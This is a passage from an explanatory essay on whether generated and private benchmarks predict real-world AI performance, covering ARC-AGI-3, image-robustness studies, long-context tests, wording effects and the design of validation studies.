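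Developers can study the public games and build many more like them, so the private games may become new examples of a familiar kind. The rise in score from below 1% to 62.7% could reflect greater general ability, practice on similar games or both, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

Results are harder to reproduce than with a secret seed, because a program can't generate replacements for the games once they are published. Outsiders have to trust the foundation's scores, and with the adapter they also can't read the reasoning that the model carries forward. A fully private test can protect its tasks by requiring entrants to submit their programs, but this rules out models that developers offer only on their own servers. In the foundation's 2025 competition on the previous benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, the best entry solved 24% of the private tasks at $0.20 per task, according to *ARC Prize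 2025* (2026).

Researchers can still run their own tests on the public games, but those games may not match the hidden ones closely enough to replace them. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* mentions an entrant in the 2026 competition who found that results on the public games did not reliably predict the leaderboard score.

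## Whether generated tests predict performance in real use

Even a test built with a secret generator measures performance only on questions that a program wrote. Someone choosing a system for real work also needs to know the test's predictive validity, or how well its scores forecast results outside the test. Researchers first studied this on a large scale in image classification, because distorting photographs by program takes much less work than collecting and labelling new ones.

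### Distorted photographs and naturally different ones

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. These included synthetic changes, in which a program alters existing images, and natural ones, which use unaltered images from another source. The synthetic changes included adversarial attacks, which are tiny alterations calculated to make a model fail, and 38 corruptions, such as noise, blur and simulated fog. The seven natural tests included the rebuilt ImageNet test, objects photographed in varied scenes, and neighbouring frames of videos.

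The collection had 78 standard models. Most of the others used a technique meant to make them robust, such as training on distorted images, and some had learned from far more data. The researchers calculated each model's effective robustness, its accuracy beyond what the ordinary score predicts. Because that figure can rise even when a model gets worse, they also calculated relative robustness. If f′ is model f with the technique added, relative robustness is

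accuracy of f′ on the changed images − accuracy of f on the changed images.

Among the non-standard models, effective robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet test had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to attacks. Robustness to corruptions therefore accounted for only about 6% of the variation in effective robustness. Models differ little in effective robustness on this test, so sampling error can weaken the correlations. The highest effective robustness that Taori and colleagues list there for an accurate model is 2.1 points, while sampling error in one model's accuracy can be about half a point. But they reached similar conclusions with the other natural tests.

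Models trained to resist attacks were one exception. They gave more consistent answers across neighbouring video frames, with an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of videos and 4.9 on the other. But their relative robustness was negative, meaning they were less accurate on these frames than ordinary models. The techniques did better on artistic renditions of ImageNet objects, where one model trained against attacks had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. Training on much more data also helped on several natural tests, although one model trained on 300 million images gained nothing on the rebuilt ImageNet test.

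Performance on some corruptions, including blur and changes in brightness, predicted robustness to natural changes better than performance on others. But training on blurred or brightened images did not make models much more robust to natural changes. A test can therefore be a useful predictor even if training on it brings little benefit.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, looked for a better selection of corruptions. They count two corruptions as overlapping if training a model on either one also helps it with the other. They used this overlap to sort 40 corruptions into six categories, such as blurs, lighting changes and colour distortions. They then drew 1,000 random selections of corruptions for each row of the table and compared 21 models' drop in accuracy on each selection with their drop on five natural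 test sets.

| Selection | Corruptions in total | Average correlation with natural losses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 from each of 2 categories | 6 | 0.668 |
| 2 from each of 3 categories | 6 | 0.694 |
| 1 from each of 6 categories | 6 | 0.716 |
| 3 from each of 4 categories | 12 | 0.720 |
| 2 from each of 6 categories | 12 | 0.740 |
| 3 from each of 6 categories | 18 | 0.748 |

Covering more categories raised the correlation even when the number of corruptions stayed the same. When the researchers replaced some of the 12 corruptions in the fifth row so that a few categories dominated, the average fell from 0.740 to as low as 0.680. Two existing collections of corruptions had averages of 0.702 and 0.650. However, both predicted better than the new selections on the rebuilt ImageNet test (0.857 and 0.920 against 0.785), and Laugros and colleagues do not explain why.

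These correlations are much higher than 0.24, but they measure something different. Better models usually lose fewer points, so two sets of losses can correlate even if no model is unusually robust. Laugros and colleagues say that their 21 models had comparable ordinary accuracy, although they range from small to very large networks. With so few models, a correlation of 0.75 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.47 to 0.89, so an improvement of 0.05 is uncertain. The evidence for covering more categories is stronger, because doing so helped on all five natural test sets.

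### Generated tests of language models

Few such comparisons are known for language models, and they use other benchmarks or users' votes as the outcome, not the results of real work. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) finds that developers and researchers rarely check benchmarks of any kind against deployment outcomes. It analyses 28 deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering, in which systems with strong scores often failed to be reliably useful. These cases were selected, so they are evidence that the problem occurs but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

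Generated tests for long documents are the best studied. A "needle in a haystack" test hides a fact in a long, irrelevant text and asks the model to find it. In *HELMET*, Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024) compared this and similar tests with tasks closer to real applications, such as summarising legal documents and answering questions with citations. Across 35 models, with inputs of 128,000 tokens, no generated test had an average rank correlation above 0.8 with these tasks.

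Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o, for example, both found the needle every time at this length, but when they had to answer with citations, GPT-4o scored 44.3 and Llama scored 2.9. Most models scored close to either 100% or zero on the needle test, so it couldn't distinguish between models within each group. Adding distracting text similar to the needle spread the scores out and made the test a better predictor. Questions about a set of retrieved passages were an even better predictor. Yen and colleagues still consider the generated tasks a useful sanity check during development.

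*CoPE* (2026), which compares ways of extending the length of text a model can handle, also reports that some generated tasks did not distinguish between the methods. On some recall tasks, every method was nearly perfect from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, although the methods differed considerably on more realistic tasks. On another, every method stayed at about 35% from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens.

More varied generated tests can predict performance better. Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Decomposition Perspective to Long-context Reasoning for LLMs*, wrote a program that scatters labelled questions through long documents. A model might have to find the document that contains labels 3 and 5, then answer the question attached to label 4 in that document. Scores on five such tests, each for a different skill, had rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.95 with the average score on three long-document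 benchmarks.

Xiao and colleagues' simplest test, which mainly requires finding things, had a correlation of 0.95 with the benchmarks, while *HELMET* found a much lower correlation for a similar needle test. A likely reason is that Xiao and colleagues' version was hard enough to separate the models, whose scores ranged from about 5% to 74%. But they used only 11 open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and larger models tend to do better on most tests, so the high correlation may partly reflect general strength. Differences in general strength don't guarantee a high correlation, though, since another team's generated test had a correlation of only 0.17 with the same benchmarks.

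Difficulty also mattered when language models wrote test questions from documents. In *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025), accuracy on generated questions correlated at 0.743 with accuracy on questions written by people. When one model wrote questions so easy that every system scored near 100%, the correlation was 0.276.

*YourBench* (2025) describes a tool that generated new versions of seven subjects from the MMLU exam. Across 56 combinations of model and subject, the correlation between old and new scores was 0.38. For average scores it was 0.96, and the paper concludes that the generated questions rank models perfectly. That conclusion is uncertain because the paper tested eight models but gives only seven data points for the averages. If the result holds, such a test can identify the better model overall but may not reliably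 show which subjects it is weak in.

Users' votes are closer to real use. The website Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking people which of two replies they prefer. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) reports a rank correlation of up to 0.70 between this ranking and its private generated tests, which use tasks such as putting text in order and predicting what comes next. However, people can prefer a reply that is wrong or doesn't help them finish their work.

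A correlation of 0.70 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most benchmarks correlate with one another. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined a public leaderboard with 12 benchmarks, including four meant to represent paid work or multi-step tool use. Among the 96 model configurations with complete scores, every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. Newer models tended to be better at nearly everything. A generated test can therefore appear to predict real use when it only separates generally strong models from weak ones.

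*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) looks for this effect in tests of common sense. It compares the scores of 23 models with their results on other tasks, and checks whether the common-sense scores improve on predictions from general ability alone. The common-sense scores predicted some tasks more consistently than others. Repairing a benchmark, for example by removing misleading cues, did not necessarily make it a better predictor. Repairing a generator makes its scores more accurate, but it may not improve prediction either, because the questions may still have little to do with real use.

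### From a score to an ability

Using a score to predict performance elsewhere also requires assumptions about what the score measures. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should state these assumptions as a "theory of capability". Most benchmarks implicitly use the simplest one, classical test theory, in which an observed score is a true score plus random error. For language models, Jo and Wilson add a term for wording:

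φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + εᵢ.

Here φᵢ is the observed result on question i, θᵢ is the model's underlying accuracy on it, s(xᵢ) is the effect of the wording xᵢ, and εᵢ is random error. A tester can recover θᵢ by averaging over wordings only if their effects average to zero. They may not in an ordinary benchmark, which has one wording per question, often all written by the same people.

Generating more instances from one template doesn't remove the error its wording introduces, because every instance shares that wording. Suppose a model's accuracy on a type of question is 80% across all natural wordings, but the template's wording lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points. With thousands of instances, the tester will get a very precise estimate of 70%.

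Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models on eight tasks, using 20 versions of each question that varied the instructions and, where possible, the order of the answer options. Accuracy on the original wording was up to 15 points above or below the average over all versions. For individual questions, results deviated from the question's average by 10 to 50 points.

The second figure probably overstates the effect of wording. The description of the method suggests that the models answered each version only once, with some randomness in their replies. In that case, a model with an 80% chance of answering each version correctly would show a deviation of about 30 points even if wording made no difference. Asking each version several times would separate the effect of wording from that of randomness. In a smaller test of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, accuracy generally shifted less, by up to about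 8 points on film recommendations and somewhat more on difficult science questions.

Item response theory can lead to a different conclusion from the same answers, because it estimates a model's ability by considering how hard the questions it got right were. One model in the study had the same accuracy on two tasks but a higher estimated ability on the one with harder questions. Neither accuracy nor estimated ability directly measures how the model would perform in real use.

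### For and against narrow tests

One argument for narrow tests is that a failure on a simple, controlled case is informative even if the case is artificial. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) took short problems in mathematics, question answering and programming, and inserted irrelevant text between the evidence and the question. Five models did substantially worse as the text grew, even when they could repeat all the evidence word for word. A low score on a real legal file could come from failing to find a clause, misunderstanding it or losing track of the question, but this experiment shows that models can do worse on long inputs even when they can find the evidence.

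A model from educational testing that Jo and Wilson describe makes the argument more exact. A test-taker who has the required skill still fails a question with probability s, a slip. One who lacks it succeeds with probability g, a guess or shortcut. A failure multiplies the odds that the skill is missing by

(1 − g) / s,

and a success multiplies the odds that it is present by (1 − s) / g. If s is 2% and g is 10%, these factors are 45 and 9.8, so one failure is stronger evidence than one success. If a shortcut gives the right answer 90% of the time, a success multiplies the odds by only 1.09, while a failure still multiplies them by 5. On a question that requires five skills, a failure doesn't show which one is missing.

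The calculation assumes that slips are rare. If a template confuses a model that has the skill, s is high and failure is weak evidence that the model lacks it. The tester therefore needs to try several wordings before drawing a conclusion.

The case against narrow tests is that a model may fail them for lack of a skill it doesn't need in real use. A model that can't list thousands of Tower of Hanoi moves may still do well in a job where it can run a program to produce them. A single artificial task also can't represent all real ones. Even among Yen and colleagues' application-style tasks, scores on answering with citations and on learning from many examples correlated poorly with scores on most of the others. A developer who improves a model's score on an unrepresentative test may not make the model any better for users, as happened with many robustness techniques for images.

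This objection doesn't apply when the artificial input is itself the danger. Taori and colleagues point out that adversarial attacks are a security problem, whether or not resistance to them helps with ordinary photographs. In other cases, a narrow test can help explain a failure, but anyone using it to choose a system needs evidence that it predicts performance on the relevant work. Jo and Wilson accept that results in use are the final test, and see explicit theories as a way to clarify what a score can predict.

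### What a validation study would have to measure

A validation study needs an outcome measured in real use. For a system that drafts replies to customers, this could be the share of drafts that staff send without correction, along with the number of serious errors. The researchers would need to run the generated test on the whole system as employees use it, including its instructions and tools, and report results separately for different kinds of case, because misleading correlations occur in text as well as in images. Stanford HAI reports them in a collection of two million comments from news sites.

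The study then has to show that the generated test adds something to general ability. One measure is the partial correlation between the generated score G and the outcome U, after removing what a general benchmark index I already predicts:

(r_GU − r_GI · r_IU) / √((1 − r_GI²)(1 − r_IU²)),

where r_GU is the correlation between G and U, and so on. Suppose the generated test has a correlation of 0.75 with the outcome, and the general index has a correlation of 0.85 with both. The partial correlation is then only about 0.10. A buyer who already knew the general index would learn almost nothing from the generated score.

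To have an 80% chance of detecting such an addition at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 85 independent systems if the partial correlation is 0.3, and about 29 if it is 0.5. Studies with 8 or 11 models are much too small. Several versions of one model also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models.

The study should also measure the same effect in real use as in the generated test. If the test measures how accuracy falls as documents get longer, the study should measure how the error rate in real use rises with document length, not just the overall error rate. Two systems with the same overall error rate could still differ on long documents in the way the test predicted. This approach is the language-model equivalent of comparing effective robustness on distorted and natural photographs.

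Finally, researchers should choose the test and the analysis before they see the outcomes, because if they try enough generator settings, one will fit by chance. Zhu's study is a partial example. He fixed his hypotheses in advance, withheld one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. Several underlying factors predicted scores on the economic benchmarks slightly better than one factor did, but one factor did better with another family of prediction methods. The withheld scores came from the same leaderboard as the rest, so the next step would be to predict results from real work instead.

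A successful validation also needs repeating on newer systems. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) adjusts existing benchmarks to predict preferences between models, then checks the adjusted versions on larger models not used in the adjustment. Generated tests need the same check because newer models may all score close to 100%.
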